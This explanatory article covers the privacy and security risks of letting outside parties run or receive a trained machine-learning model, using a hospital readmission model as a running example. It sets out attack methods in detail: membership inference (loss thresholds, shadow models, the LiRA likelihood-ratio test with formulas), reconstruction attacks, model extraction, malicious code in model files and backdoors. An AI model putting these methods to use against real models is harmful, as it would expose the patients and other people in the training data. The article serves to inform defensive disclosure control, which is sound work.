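# Security risks of giving third parties a trained machine-learning model to run

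## What does it mean to let an outside party run code on a trained model?

Hospitals, banks and statistical offices train machine-learning models on records that they are not allowed to publish, and other organisations often want to use those models. A trained model is a program whose behaviour depends on numbers learned from data, and using it requires running code on it. Letting an outsider do this creates two kinds of security risk. The outsider may learn about the people in the data, and the model or the outsider's code may damage the machines involved. How serious each risk is depends a good deal on exactly what the parties exchange.

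Suppose a hospital has trained a model to estimate the chance that a discharged patient will be readmitted within thirty days. The model is a neural network with 10 million parameters, trained on the records of 10,000 patients from a region of 1,000,000 people. A software company wants to run it inside a discharge-planning product.

### The model as an object

The simplest model that could do this job is a logistic regression. It multiplies each input (age, earlier admissions, length of stay) by a weight, adds up the products and converts the total into a probability. Those weights are its parameters. A neural network repeats that kind of arithmetic in layers, with each layer taking the previous layer's outputs as its inputs. The network's parameters are mostly the weights on the connections between layers. Its architecture is the number of layers, the number of units in each and the pattern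 of connections between them. Developers choose the architecture before training, which then sets the parameters.

Training is a search for good parameter values. Write f(x; θ) for the network's prediction on a patient's record x when its parameters are θ, and y for what actually happened to that patient. The training program starts from arbitrary values of θ and adjusts them in small steps to reduce the average loss

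L(θ) = (1/n) Σ loss(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

over the n = 10,000 training patients, where the loss is a penalty that grows as the prediction moves away from the outcome. Inference is what happens afterwards: the parameters stay as they are, a new record goes in and a probability comes out. "Running a model" usually means inference. Somebody who holds the parameters can also resume training, cut the network into pieces or read the numbers one by one.

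A saved model file can hold more than the architecture and parameters. *Disclosure control of machine learning models from trusted research environments (TRE)* (Mansouri-Benssassi, Rogers and colleagues, 2023) also lists the configuration, which may include the names of variables in the training data, and the state of the optimiser (the routine that adjusted the parameters), which is saved so that training can restart. Some files also contain training records. A k-nearest-neighbours model predicts by looking up the most similar past cases, and a support vector machine keeps a subset of the cases it was fitted to, so neither works without real rows inside it. A researcher could easily export such a model without realising that it contains those rows. The hospital's network stores no rows by design, so anything it retains about patients is in its weights.

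The model file can't be used until code rebuilds the network from it, and that code often comes with the model. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) explains that a configuration file is enough to describe standard layers, but many newer architectures have custom components that only code can specify, so developers ship Python files alongside the weights. The recipient's machine then runs those files with the recipient's permissions.

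### Overfitting and memorisation

A low loss on the 10,000 training patients doesn't by itself show that a network will do well on new patients. The network may have learned patterns that hold for patients in general, or it may have overfit, fitting the peculiarities of these particular records. Developers detect overfitting by comparing the loss on the training records with the loss on records they held back, and a wider gap means worse overfitting.

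Small training sets, records with many fields and oversized networks all make a model more likely to memorise its training records, according to DARE UK's *Recommendations for disclosure control of trained Machine Learning (ML) models* (2022), a green paper from a British programme for research data infrastructure. The hospital's model has 1,000 parameters for every patient. At the usual four bytes each, that is 4 kilobytes per patient, more than many rows of a patient table take up. The model therefore has room for record-level detail, but it may not have stored any, since large networks often predict well on new cases despite having more parameters than examples.

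A model memorises when it retains details of particular training records, and this can happen without overfitting. Mansouri-Benssassi and colleagues cite work by Carlini and others showing that GPT-2, an early large language model, had memorised sensitive text without being overfitted. This is possible partly because overfitting is measured as an average over all records, which can hide a few badly exposed people.

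Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues (2026), in *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes*, define an output's leakage as the extent to which it depends on one individual's data. As a thought experiment, suppose the network is trained twice, once with a given patient's record and once without. For a 78-year-old with heart failure, one of several hundred such patients, the two networks would probably behave almost identically. For the only 19-year-old with a rare metabolic disease, they might give visibly different predictions on her record.

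On this view, a trained model can fall anywhere between an aggregate statistic and a copy of the original records. In one of the same paper's scenarios, a hospital releases a logistic regression with a handful of coefficients, fitted to several thousand patients. That model is plausibly close to an aggregate statistic. DARE UK's team found that a person cannot tell by eye whether a model discloses anything, so nobody can tell where the 10-million-parameter network falls by looking at it.

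### Three arrangements

The hospital can send the company the file, which is called release. The company can then run whatever it likes on its own machines, including millions of predictions, further training and inspection of the weights, and the hospital sees none of it. The hospital can have the company sign a licence that forbids attempts to extract personal data, as DARE UK recommends, but it has no technical means of noticing a breach and cannot take the file back. A partial safeguard is to lock the model inside software or a medical device that restricts queries. DARE UK accepts this option but warns that such locks are relatively easy to hack compared with a secure web service. Because the company controls the hardware that holds the file, it is safer to treat a locked model as released.

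Alternatively, the company sends its code to the hospital, which runs it alongside the model on its own machine. The hospital can read the code first, log what it does, cap its computing time, block its internet access and check the results before they leave. It can also end the arrangement at any time, although it can't take back results it has already released.

Two existing designs come close to this. In *Machine learning models in trusted research environments*, Ritchie, Tilbrook and colleagues (2023) mention remote job servers, whose users submit code and get results back without seeing the data. Brännvall and colleagues describe a secure processing environment, where users do work with the data, but they have defined roles and restricted computing power, their activity is monitored, and every output must pass a review called an airlock. Both designs were developed for access to data,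 so using them for a trained model means treating its parameters as confidential data too.

The most restrictive option is a query service. The company submits a patient's record over the web and receives a probability. The hospital decides who may send queries, how often, and whether the service returns a precise probability or only a yes or no. It can also switch the service off. These limits give incomplete protection. Brännvall and colleagues point out that a client can spread its queries over many accounts, that some attacks succeed even when the service returns only labels, and that a client can keep old answers and apply a stronger attack to them years later.

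Sending code and sending queries are both hosted access, because the model stays on the hospital's machines. External code execution covers releasing the model and running code the company sends, because in both cases the company chooses what program runs on the model.

Security researchers also classify attackers by what they can see. An attacker with black-box access sees only the model's outputs, while one with white-box access also sees its parameters and internal computations. (Ritchie and colleagues call these attackers "blind" and "sighted".) A query service gives black-box access, and releasing the model gives white-box access. Code on the hospital's machine may have either, depending on whether the hospital lets it read the weights or only call the model. Mansouri-Benssassi and colleagues hold that white-box access generally carries the greater risk. This is surely right, but for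 some attacks the difference is smaller than the names suggest. Brännvall and colleagues note that the best-established methods for working out who was in the training data use only a model's outputs. For those methods, release mostly adds the ability to make unlimited, unmonitored queries.

### Trusted research environments

Much of the literature on model release comes from people who run trusted research environments (TREs), also known as safe havens or secure data environments. A TRE is a secure computing facility where approved researchers analyse confidential records, usually by remote login, and staff check everything before it leaves. Many TREs follow the Five Safes, a framework by the economist Felix Ritchie. Safe people are trained and authorised researchers, and safe projects are those the data owners have approved as being for public benefit. Safe data has no direct identifiers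 and includes only what the project needs. A safe setting prevents unauthorised use, and safe outputs are results that staff have screened for personal information.

Trusted research environments (TREs) are already a well-developed way to let outsiders run code beside confidential material. A researcher who trains a model inside one and asks to take it out is asking for release instead of hosted access, and the output check is the only safeguard between the two. Staff designed their checks for tables, graphs and regressions that a person can read. Ritchie and colleagues describe a trained model as a binary file with possibly millions of parameters, which only a computer can assess. Members of the same research group interviewed 14 British and 6 international TREs and found no mature process for checking models at any of them.

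DARE UK divides the remedies into two groups. Model disclosure controls make the model safe enough to hand over, assuming an attacker can query it without limit. Model query controls leave the model unchanged and restrict who may use it and how. These correspond closely to the choice between releasing the model and offering it through a query service, and DARE UK does not recommend either over the other.

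Practice has changed since then. Eastern England Secure Data Environment's *Eastern England SDE Researcher Model Disclosure Control SOP* (2026) sets out how researchers should assess a model's privacy risks before exporting it. *How to safely RELEASE-AI models* (Crespi-Boixader, Li and colleagues, 2026) offers TREs a framework of 28 statements, each assigned to a responsible role, covering a project from its design to the model's release. This work is largely precautionary. DARE UK's 2022 literature search found no case of a data breach from a trained model, which DARE UK attributed to how new such models were, particularly in health.

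### Who is protecting what from whom

The patients whose records were used in training don't want anyone to learn facts about them, but they take no part in the negotiation. The data custodian, which is responsible for those records, has to keep its promises of confidentiality to the patients. The model builder wants to prevent the model from being copied. The recipient needs a model that does what the builder claims and won't harm the recipient's systems, and it may have its own code and customer records to keep private. The host, who runs the machine, has to protect it and everything else on it.

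One organisation can have several of these roles. The hospital is both custodian and builder, and under hosted access it is also the host. After a release, the company becomes the host. In a TRE, the custodian, the facility and the researchers who build the model are often separate bodies. Mansouri-Benssassi and colleagues see a legal problem with this, because once the model has left the TRE, it may be unclear who is responsible for a later breach unless a contract specifies it.

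*Privacy and Security Implications of Cloud-Based AI Services* (2024) defines a trust boundary as the line between an area where a system's designers assume trust and one where they do not. Any data or code that crosses the boundary needs checking. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) draws five such boundaries in a hosted language-model service, including one between customers who share a machine. The important boundary for the hospital is the one between itself and the company, and harm can cross it in three directions.

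A company that receives a trained model, or someone who breaks into that company, could test whether a named person's data was in the training set (membership inference), infer a missing fact about somebody (attribute inference), reconstruct training records, or copy the model by using its answers (model extraction).

The model file can also put the recipient at risk. In some formats, deserialisation (rebuilding a program object from a stored file) can execute instructions hidden in the file. A file that loads cleanly may still contain a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. The hospital need not be malicious for any of this to happen, since the threat scenarios described by Siddiq and colleagues include hijacked accounts and tampering in transit.

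Outside code can also harm the host. The company's program might access the patient records as well as the model, disrupt other work on the machine, or hide the model's parameters in a results file that looks harmless. TREs already face a similar risk of hidden data. DARE UK lists researchers deliberately hiding data in files submitted for release as one of its main types of risk.

(A query carries data the other way too: the company's customers' records pass through the hospital's server. Every cloud customer has that exposure, whether or not a model is involved.)

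| Attack | Release of the file | Outside code on the owner's machine | Queries only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference about people in the training data | Possible, without limit and unseen | Possible, but logged and subject to output checks | Possible within the query limits |
| Recovery of training records | Possible, with full view of the parameters | Possible if the results get past the output check | Possible, usually harder |
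| Copying the model | Recipient already has a copy | Possible if parameters or enough answers get out | Possible by training a new model on the answers |
| Hostile code in the model file | Threatens the recipient | Threatens the host, if someone else built the model | Threatens the host, if someone else built the model |
| Backdoor | Threatens the recipient, who can inspect the file | Threatens whoever relies on the results; inspection depends on what the host permits | Threatens the recipient, who cannot inspect the file |
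| Attack on the host by outside code | Does not arise for the owner | The main added danger | Limited to flaws in the query interface |

A query service would be best for the hospital on most of these rows. It might not be best for the company, which could not open the file to look for a backdoor and would have to take the hospital's word for what the model does. Letting the company run its own code on the model would allow some inspection, but the hospital would then have an outsider's program running on its machine.

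## Is releasing a model like releasing statistics or an anonymised dataset?

Hospitals and statistical offices have long released statistics drawn from confidential records, such as tables and averages, and datasets with the identifying details removed. The standard European manual on doing this safely is the *Handbook on Statistical Disclosure Control* by Hundepool, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues (2025), now in its second edition. The first edition came out of a centre of excellence launched in 2005. If a trained model is similar enough to a statistic or an anonymised dataset, these organisations can apply the existing rules for releasing those.

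### How checkers treat statistics

Suppose the hospital publishes a table in which one cell shows a single 19-year-old readmitted with a rare metabolic disease. Anyone who knows her learns something about her health. Output checkers therefore require each cell to contain a minimum number of people. According to *The SACRO guide to statistical output checking* (Ritchie, 2023), textbooks use three, the only value with a clear statistical justification. If a cell holds two people, either can subtract their own value from the total to get the other's. Most organisations now ask for five or ten, partly for a margin of error and partly to protect against differencing.

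Differencing means comparing two statistics that cover almost the same people. If the mean stay of 21 patients is 6 days, they stayed 126 days in total. If the mean for 20 of them is 5 days, those 20 stayed 100 days, so the other patient stayed 26 days. Both groups meet a minimum count of ten, so this threshold can make differencing less likely but can't rule it out. Ritchie (2022) traces the figure of ten to an analysis of random data at the UK Office for National Statistics in the early 2000s. The analysis, which has since been lost, suggested that opportunities for differencing fall very quickly once the threshold passes five or six, and ten seemed comfortably safe.

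Checkers also look for dominance, where one very large value mostly determines an average, and for class disclosure, where everyone in a group shares a trait. For example, the statement "Every patient on this ward tested positive" reveals each patient's result, however many patients there are.

Checking every figure this closely would take too long, so checkers sort statistics into "safe" and "unsafe" types. Unsafe statistics have a meaningful disclosure risk, so somebody has to assess each one before release, while safe statistics need only light administrative checks. The classification depends on the statistic's mathematical form, not on how sensitive the underlying data is. Frequency tables, means, medians, maxima and survival tables are unsafe, while standard deviations and regression coefficients are safe.

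Regression coefficients matter most here, because the simplest machine-learning models are regressions. Ritchie and colleagues give two reasons for treating them as safe. In practice the coefficients don't reveal individual records, and differencing fails because adding one patient changes every coefficient at once. The exception is a regression that is really a table. Suppose the hospital fits

length of stay = a + b × d

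where d is 1 for patients with a certain rare disease and 0 for everyone else. Then a is the mean stay of patients without the disease, and a + b is the mean stay of patients with it. If only one patient has it, a + b is her exact length of stay. Checkers guard against this by confirming that the regression does not include every possible combination of its categories, and that the number of records exceeds the number of coefficients by some margin, usually at least ten.

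In *Analyzing the disclosure risk of regression coefficients*, Ritchie (2019) concluded that linear regression coefficients pose no substantive risk in realistic environments. He had once advised withholding at least one coefficient from every release, but later decided that the dangerous cases were too unlikely to justify this. His guide also assumes that researchers are honest, and tells checkers to release an output unless they can describe a plausible chain of events leading to a breach. This seems reasonable for a regression with a dozen coefficients. But by the guide's own account it rests on one or two papers, and it is a judgement about how people use regressions, so it does not automatically extend to other models that have coefficients.

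### When aggregates give people away

The best-known case of apparently harmless aggregate data revealing individuals comes from genetics. Studies of the genetic causes of disease compare patients with other people at hundreds of thousands of positions in the genome. Researchers used to publish how common each variant was among the patients, partly because they believed these pooled frequencies hid the individuals. *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures* (Homer, Szelinger and colleagues, 2008) showed that someone who already has a person's genotype can test whether that person is in the pool.

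At position j, let Yⱼ be the frequency of a variant in the person's own DNA (0, 0.5 or 1, since people carry two copies), Mⱼ its frequency in the pool and Pⱼ its frequency in a reference population. The test computes

Dⱼ = |Yⱼ − Pⱼ| − |Yⱼ − Mⱼ|

which is positive when the person is closer to the pool than to the population. It then averages D over all positions and divides by the standard error.

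Suppose a study has 100 participants and a variant has a population frequency of 0.30. A participant whose own value is 0.5 shifts the expected pool frequency by (0.5 − 0.3)/100 = 0.002. Random variation in who joins the study typically shifts it by about 0.03, so an attacker can learn almost nothing from a single position. But averaging over 50,000 independent positions divides the random variation by about 224, which makes a consistent shift of 0.002 detectable.

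In simulations, 10,000 to 50,000 positions were enough to detect people who contributed between 10% and 0.1% of the DNA. Homer and colleagues also made physical mixtures of DNA from more than 40 people and identified every contributor without a false positive. The attacker needs the target's genotype and a reference population of similar ancestry. If everyone in the pool has a particular disease, detecting someone in it also reveals their diagnosis. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, responded by closing public access to aggregate frequencies from the studies they funded, as Church, Heeney and colleagues (2009) recount in *Public Access to Genome-Wide Data*.

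The test is harder to use than it first appeared. Braun, Rowe and colleagues (2009), in *Needles in the Haystack*, tried it on 200 women who were in neither of two large study groups. At a threshold that should have given 5% false positives, it wrongly placed 69% of them in one of the groups. Using about 50,000 positions instead of 481,382 cut this to 21%. The main cause of these errors was that people inherit neighbouring stretches of DNA together, so the positions are not independent. Small differences in ancestry also add up over so many positions. A stricter threshold reduced false positives to 0.5% but found only 36% of the real members. Still, with all the positions included, members and non-members had clearly different scores, so the frequencies do leak membership, but an attacker would have difficulty knowing where to set the threshold.

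In 2018 NIH reopened access to summary results from most studies. In *Protecting Participants, Empowering Researchers* (2018), it judged the privacy risk low but provided for extra protection in some cases, such as studies of isolated populations or stigmatising traits. The risk seemed low partly because an attacker would need the target's genome, and anyone who has that already knows a great deal about the target. *Haplotype-based membership inference from summary genomic data* later weakened this argument by describing an attack that looks for rare stretches of DNA in the pool and doesn't require anyone's full genome.

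Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim had proved a more general result in 2003. Imagine a database that holds one secret bit for each of n people, such as whether they have HIV. An attacker may ask how many people in any subset have it, and every answer is within E of the truth. If the attacker asks about every subset and then finds any list of n bits that fits all the answers, that list is wrong about at most 4E people.

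The proof starts with the patients whom the attacker's list wrongly marks as positive. The true count of positives in this group is zero, and the list's count is the size of the group. Both counts are within E of the same answer, so the group has at most 2E members. By the same argument, the list wrongly marks at most 2E patients as negative. With 10,000 patients and answers accurate to within 100, the attacker would therefore classify at least 96% of the patients correctly.

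Nobody can ask 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ questions, but Dinur and Nissim also gave an efficient attack, in which the number of random subsets grows only slightly faster than n. It works when the errors are well below √n, which is 100 for this hospital. Later researchers showed that a version of it still works when nearly a quarter of the answers are arbitrary, as long as the rest are accurate enough.

The attacker must know who is in each subset and get answers about a great many overlapping subsets. A hospital's annual report doesn't meet these conditions, but an automated query system might. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* credits this discovery with leading directly to differential privacy, which limits how much one person's record can affect the results. The discovery also means that a custodian cannot judge each answer separately, because answers that are harmless alone can together expose nearly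 everyone.

### How anonymised datasets fail

A dataset keeps a row for every person, so it starts with weaker privacy protection. Mansouri-Benssassi and colleagues distinguish de-identification, which removes direct identifiers such as names, from anonymisation, which must make people completely unidentifiable. A custodian can de-identify a dataset thoroughly and still fall well short of anonymising it.

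The gap comes from quasi-identifiers, fields that identify nobody on their own but may do so together. In the 1990s the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney obtained hospital records of Massachusetts state employees with the names removed, and compared them with Cambridge's voter roll. Six voters shared Governor William Weld's date of birth. Three of them were men, and only one of those men lived in his postcode area, so she could identify his medical record. In 2000 she estimated that 87% of Americans were probably unique on date of birth, sex and five-digit postcode. Philippe Golle repeated the calculation in 2006 with newer census data and got 63%.

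Sweeney and Pierangela Samarati developed k-anonymity as a remedy. A dataset is k-anonymous if every row has the same quasi-identifiers as at least k − 1 others. To reach k = 5, the hospital could replace dates of birth with ten-year age bands, shorten the postcodes and delete any rows that still matched fewer than four others. An attacker who knew a patient's age, sex and address could then narrow her down to five rows at best.

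This protects against being matched to one row, which may not be enough. If all five rows in a patient's group say "HIV positive", the attacker learns the diagnosis without knowing which row is the patient's. An attacker can also combine two k-anonymous datasets. Suppose a woman attended two hospitals, and the diagnoses in her group are cancer, asthma and HIV in the first dataset, and HIV, diabetes and gout in the second. If both hospitals recorded the same condition for her, it must be HIV.

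The method also depends on the custodian guessing which fields an attacker might know, and in a detailed dataset almost any field could help identify someone. Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov showed this in 2008 with film ratings that Netflix had released for about 500,000 subscribers. An attacker who had eight of a subscriber's ratings, with dates accurate to within two weeks, could single out that subscriber's record in 99% of cases, even if two of the ratings were wrong. A discharge record with admission dates, diagnoses and prescriptions is at least as distinctive. Making all those fields coarse enough for each patient to match at least four others would leave little worth analysing.

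Sampling gives some protection. The hospital's 10,000 patients come from a region of a million people, so a row that is unique in the file might also fit several people outside it. Statisticians therefore estimate how many unique rows are also unique in the population. *Issues in Estimating Reidentification Risk Using Log-Linear Models in Complex Survey Samples* (2026) argues that survey data needs a check for re-identification even when the custodian has used differential privacy. But sampling does little against an attacker who already knows that the target was a patient.

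### Does a model count as a safe statistic?

A trained model has the features that make regression coefficients safe, but it is less like a regression in how much it contains and what people use it for. Ritchie and colleagues point out that a model estimates summary parameters, that none of these need belong to a particular person, and that adding a record before refitting should change them all. In these respects, a model is much more like a regression than a dataset.

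Size is the most obvious difference. A very large statistical model might have about a hundred coefficients, while the hospital's network has 10 million parameters. Under the standard check for a regression, the number of records must exceed the number of coefficients by at least ten. With 10,000 records, the difference is 9,980 for a logistic regression with 20 coefficients and minus 9,990,000 for the network. The hospital therefore can't use this check to call the network safe, but the result doesn't prove that the network discloses anything, because the rule was made for ordinary regressions.

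Complexity is also an unreliable guide to the risk of releasing a model. Ritchie's classification follows the usual assumption that complications only reduce the risk, so it judges each statistic in its simplest form, and his 2019 paper treats more complex regressions as safer cases of the linear one. But going from a logistic regression to a neural network adds millions of free parameters, and Ritchie and colleagues expect this to raise the chance of exposing somebody, especially people with unusual values that the model has adjusted to fit. However, Mansouri-Benssassi and colleagues warn that support vector machines and tree-based models may be riskier than more complex models.

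Models and statistics also differ in purpose. In an example from Ritchie and colleagues, a statistician asks whether tall people are better at basketball, while a machine-learning developer asks how good a particular person is likely to be. Predicting outcomes for individuals makes custodians uneasy, which is only partly justified. If the network predicts readmission equally well for patients who were never in its training data, nobody can tell from an accurate prediction about a patient whether her record was used. The concern is that the network may treat training patients differently, because membership inference relies on that difference.

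A checker can read every number in a published table, but nobody can review all of a model's outputs in advance, because it will return an answer for any patient the recipient invents. The result of Dinur and Nissim doesn't apply directly, because the network predicts outcomes rather than counting patients in chosen subsets. Repeated queries also can't extract more about the patients than the network's parameters contain, but this limit is weak for a network with 1,000 parameters per patient, and weaker still for the model types that store actual records.

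New kinds of model also appear faster than anyone can classify them. Ritchie and colleagues say that no fundamentally new statistical models have appeared during the lifetime of today's TREs, whereas machine-learning architectures change continually. But researchers export far fewer trained models than regressions, so a TRE can spend much longer on each. This is probably the most useful practical point in their comparison, because it means a custodian could review models case by case without first deciding which types are safe.

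### What counts as disclosure?

According to Ritchie and colleagues, whether a custodian can treat a model as an ordinary regression, even if it has many more parameters, depends on a definition of disclosure that nobody has worked out for models. They take seriously the argument for doing so, which is that a useful model smooths over differences between individuals, so whatever an attacker reconstructs from it will be somewhat wrong.

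The traditional literature is about recovering a single value, such as whether an outsider could estimate one person's figure too closely from a total or average. It doesn't discuss whether approximately recovering several values for the same person counts as a breach. Suppose an attack on the hospital's network suggests a woman of about 78 with heart failure, three earlier admissions and a stay of roughly two weeks. Her neighbours might recognise her even if every number is slightly off. Ritchie and colleagues make the same point about images. They show an image reconstructed from a model trained on public data and ask whether it would breach confidentiality if the original were private, even though the two visibly differ. Clinicians who had treated an unusual tumour might recognise an imperfect copy of the scan.

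Decision trees sort patients through a series of yes-or-no questions. If every training patient who reaches an end point of the tree had the same outcome, that is a class disclosure. A statistician who found one in a table would consider whether it mattered, but a large tree may contain hundreds, separated by tiny variations in the inputs. Ritchie and colleagues leave open whether any single one of them matters.

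This stems from a disagreement about whose judgement counts. Computer scientists tend to picture an expert attacker and measure how often an attack is right. Statisticians and TRE staff also worry about a non-specialist who merely thinks they have identified someone. Ritchie's guide describes an imaginary street survey in Cardiff, where the table shows exactly one person who doesn't speak Welsh and supports independence. The table does little to identify that person, but a reader may decide it must be somebody they know, and the data owner then has to deal with the complaint.

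Both standards have gaps. A person wrongly identified as a patient can still suffer for it, so the genomic test's 69% false-positive rate would not have protected the women it picked out. Avoiding anything that looks disclosive does not work for a model file, which has no suspicious cells for a reviewer to spot. For models, the custodian has to rely on measured attack rates, and Ritchie and colleagues found no agreement on what rate is acceptable.

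### Where a model is safer than a dataset

Despite these difficulties, a model is often safer to release than a dataset. Someone who receives a dataset has every row from the start, and linking one row to a name reveals all the fields in that row. Extracting records from a model takes effort, as Mansouri-Benssassi and colleagues note when they contrast such attacks with a laptop full of records left on a train. The result is usually partial and uncertain. However, if a model stores its training records, the hospital should treat it as a dataset.

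Releasing the model is also preferable because it reveals no more about the patients than releasing the exact rows it was trained on, since anyone with those rows could train a model on them. But this holds only if the published rows are the same as the training rows. If the hospital blurs ages and postcodes in the published dataset but trains the network on exact ones, the network may reveal details that the dataset leaves out.

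| | Aggregate statistics | Anonymised dataset | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the recipient gets | A fixed set of counts, averages or coefficients | One row per person, without direct identifiers | Parameters that produce an answer for any input; some types include training rows |
| How people are exposed | Small cells, differencing, or many accurate answers combined | Linkage to a named source through shared fields | Traces of individual records in the predictions or parameters |
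| What an attacker learns | Anything from an exact value to an uncertain guess about membership | The whole row, if the match is right | Usually something approximate; exact records if the model stores them |
| What a checker can do | Read each figure and apply thresholds | Count matching rows and estimate how many are unique in the population | Measure risk by computer, without an agreed pass mark |
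| Main weakness of the rules | They consider outputs separately, while attackers can combine them | They depend on guessing what attackers already know | They do not settle when an approximate reconstruction counts as disclosure |
| Maturity of the rules | Long established for tables and means, thinner for regressions | Long established, with well-documented failures | Still developing |

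## Can a recipient learn whether a person was in the training data, or infer facts about them?

A recipient can sometimes work out whether a particular patient's record was in the training data, and can sometimes infer a missing fact about her. The reliability of these attacks depends on how the hospital trained the model and what the recipient already knew.

As with the pooled DNA, learning that someone is a member can reveal a diagnosis. In one of DARE UK's invented examples, researchers publish a model that predicts how cancer patients will respond to a drug, so anyone who finds out that a well-known Member of Parliament was in the training data learns that he had cancer. In another, a model trained on drug users predicts who will become insolvent. It gives probabilities near 75% or 25% for study participants and near 50% for everyone else, and a recruitment agency uses this difference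 to avoid interviewing likely drug users. Membership in the readmission model's training data would show only that someone had been an inpatient, but the hospital has to keep that confidential too.

### From a low loss to a likelihood ratio

The attacker has a person's record, including the true outcome, and wants to know whether it was in the training set. The simplest method, which Yeom and colleagues described in 2018, uses the model's loss on that record. For a model that outputs probabilities, the loss is usually −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the true outcome. If a patient was readmitted, the loss is 0.11 if the model had put the chance of readmission at 0.9, and 0.92 if it had put it at 0.4. Training lowers the loss on training records, so the attacker classifies any record with a loss below some threshold as part of the training set.

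A low loss doesn't prove that a patient's record was used, because some patients are easy to predict. A healthy 30-year-old recovering from a routine operation will have a low loss whether or not his record was in the training data. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) tried the loss threshold on an image classifier and found it right 60% of the time when half the images were members. But of the 1% of images with the lowest losses, only 48% were members, which is worse than random guessing. The 1% with the highest losses were all non-members, so the attack was good at ruling out membership but useless for confirming it.

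Shokri and colleagues had introduced a more elaborate method in 2017. The attacker trains several imitations of the target, called shadow models, on similar data that she chooses, so she knows which records each one was trained on. She uses their outputs on members and non-members to train another model to tell the two apart, then applies that model to the target's outputs. This takes much more computation than checking the loss, but Carlini and colleagues found it little better at identifying members with confidence. Like the loss check, it doesn't adjust for how hard each record is to predict.

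Their own method, the likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA), does. For each person, the attacker trains some shadow models with her record and some without it, and notes the probability p that each gives to her true outcome. The attacker rescales these probabilities as

φ = log(p / (1 − p))

because the rescaled values roughly follow a bell curve. The models trained with her record give a mean μ_in and standard deviation σ_in, and the others give μ_out and σ_out. The attacker then queries the target once, computes φ from its answer, and calculates

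Λ = N(φ; μ_in, σ_in²) / N(φ; μ_out, σ_out²)

where N is the height of the bell curve at φ. A large Λ means that the target's answer is much more typical of models trained with her record than of models trained without it.

Suppose the hospital's network gives a probability of 0.95 to the true outcome for both the 19-year-old with the rare metabolic disease and the 78-year-old with heart failure. Both then have the same loss and the same φ, 2.94. For the 19-year-old, φ averages 3 in shadow models trained with her record and 0 in those trained without it, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. Her Λ is about 76, which is strong evidence that she was in the training data. The 78-year-old's record barely changes the network, so her averages are 2.9 and 2.7, with the same standard deviation. Her Λ is about 1.03, so the attacker learns almost nothing about whether she was in the data.

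This attack takes little compute against small models. Carlini and colleagues used 256 shadow models for most of their tests, and one of their smaller image classifiers took six minutes to train, so a full set would take about a day on one machine. The attacker also needs data similar to the target model's training data, though the two need not overlap. A company selling discharge software might well have such data from other hospitals. A version of the attack that needs less compute trains only models without the target record, so an attacker can prepare them before choosing whom to investigate.

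### Why average accuracy misleads

Researchers used to judge these attacks mainly by average accuracy. Carlini and colleagues object by comparing two imaginary attacks. One is always right about a known 0.1% of people and guesses at random for the rest, while the other is right 50.05% of the time about everyone. Both have the same average accuracy. Used against the hospital, the first would expose ten of the 10,000 training patients with certainty, while the second would do barely better than guessing for any patient.

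"Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles" recommends reporting an attack's true positive rate (the share of training examples, or members, that it identifies) at a low false positive rate (the share of non-members that it wrongly labels as members). At a false positive rate of 0.1%, LiRA identified 8.4% of members on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, while the loss threshold identified practically none. Their average accuracies were much closer, at 63.8% and 59.4%.

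Many papers instead report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that an attack gives a random member a higher score than a random non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Like accuracy, AUC is an average, so an attack that exposes only a few people may have an AUC barely above 0.5.

### How often is an accusation right?

Even a low false positive rate can produce many false accusations, because most people in the region were never in the training data. If π is the share of members among the people the attacker tests, T the true positive rate and F the false positive rate, the chance that an accusation is right is

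P = πT / (πT + (1 − π)F)

The hospital's 10,000 patients are 1% of the region's 1,000,000 people. If the company tests the whole region using an attack with a 5% true-positive rate and a 0.1% false-positive rate, it correctly flags 500 patients and wrongly flags 990 other people, so about 34% of those flagged are patients. An attack with a 60% true-positive rate and a 40% false-positive rate flags 6,000 patients and 396,000 other people, so only about 1.5% of those flagged are patients. DARE UK uses the same rates to make the point that an attack that looks better than chance may be nearly worthless in practice.

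The share π is called the prior because it is the probability of membership before the attack. DARE UK suggests setting it to the proportion of the population used for training. That suits an attacker who knows only that the target lives in the region. Someone who knows the target personally may start with a much higher prior.

| Prior | What the attacker might know | Accusations right (5% true, 0.1% false positives) | Accusations right (60% true, 40% false positives) |
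|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | She lives in the region | About 34% | About 1.5% |
| 10% | She is one of 100,000 residents with a condition that often leads to admission, and all 10,000 patients came from that group | About 85% | About 14% |
| 50% | She was away from work for a week, and a stay in this hospital seems as likely as a holiday | About 98% | 60% |

A colleague with a 50% prior could therefore become almost certain by using the same attack that would leave a stranger mostly wrong. But someone with a high prior may also have little left to learn. If the colleague already knew that she had been an inpatient, and was unsure only whether the hospital had used her record, he would learn nothing about her health from a correct accusation.

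An accusation that is 34% likely to be right would be weak evidence in a dispute, but membership is still 34 times as likely as it was before the accusation, and an insurer might think that worth following up. These calculations also apply the same rates to everyone, but the 5% of members whom an attack finds may be mostly unusual patients, like the 19-year-old, whom it would find nearly every time.

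### How well does the attack work on a well-trained model?

*Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jebreel and Sánchez, 2026) argues that earlier tests made LiRA look too strong because the models attacked were often overconfident about their training data. In the paper's copy of the original setup on CIFAR-10, the model's loss was 71 times as high on new images as on training images, even though its accuracy differed by only about six percentage points. Standard measures against overfitting, such as randomly altering the training images, brought the ratio below 2.

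This made the attack much weaker. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, LiRA found 10.3% of members in the original model, 2.7% after the measures against overfitting, and 0.5% when the developers also started from a model already trained on other images. Accuracy on new images rose at each step. The hospital's records are more like the study's table of shopping records, where the measures cut the share of members found from 4.5% to 0.8% but lowered accuracy by nearly two percentage points. At 0.8%, if each person tested had a 1% prior chance of being in the training data, about 8% of those the attack identified as members would actually be members.

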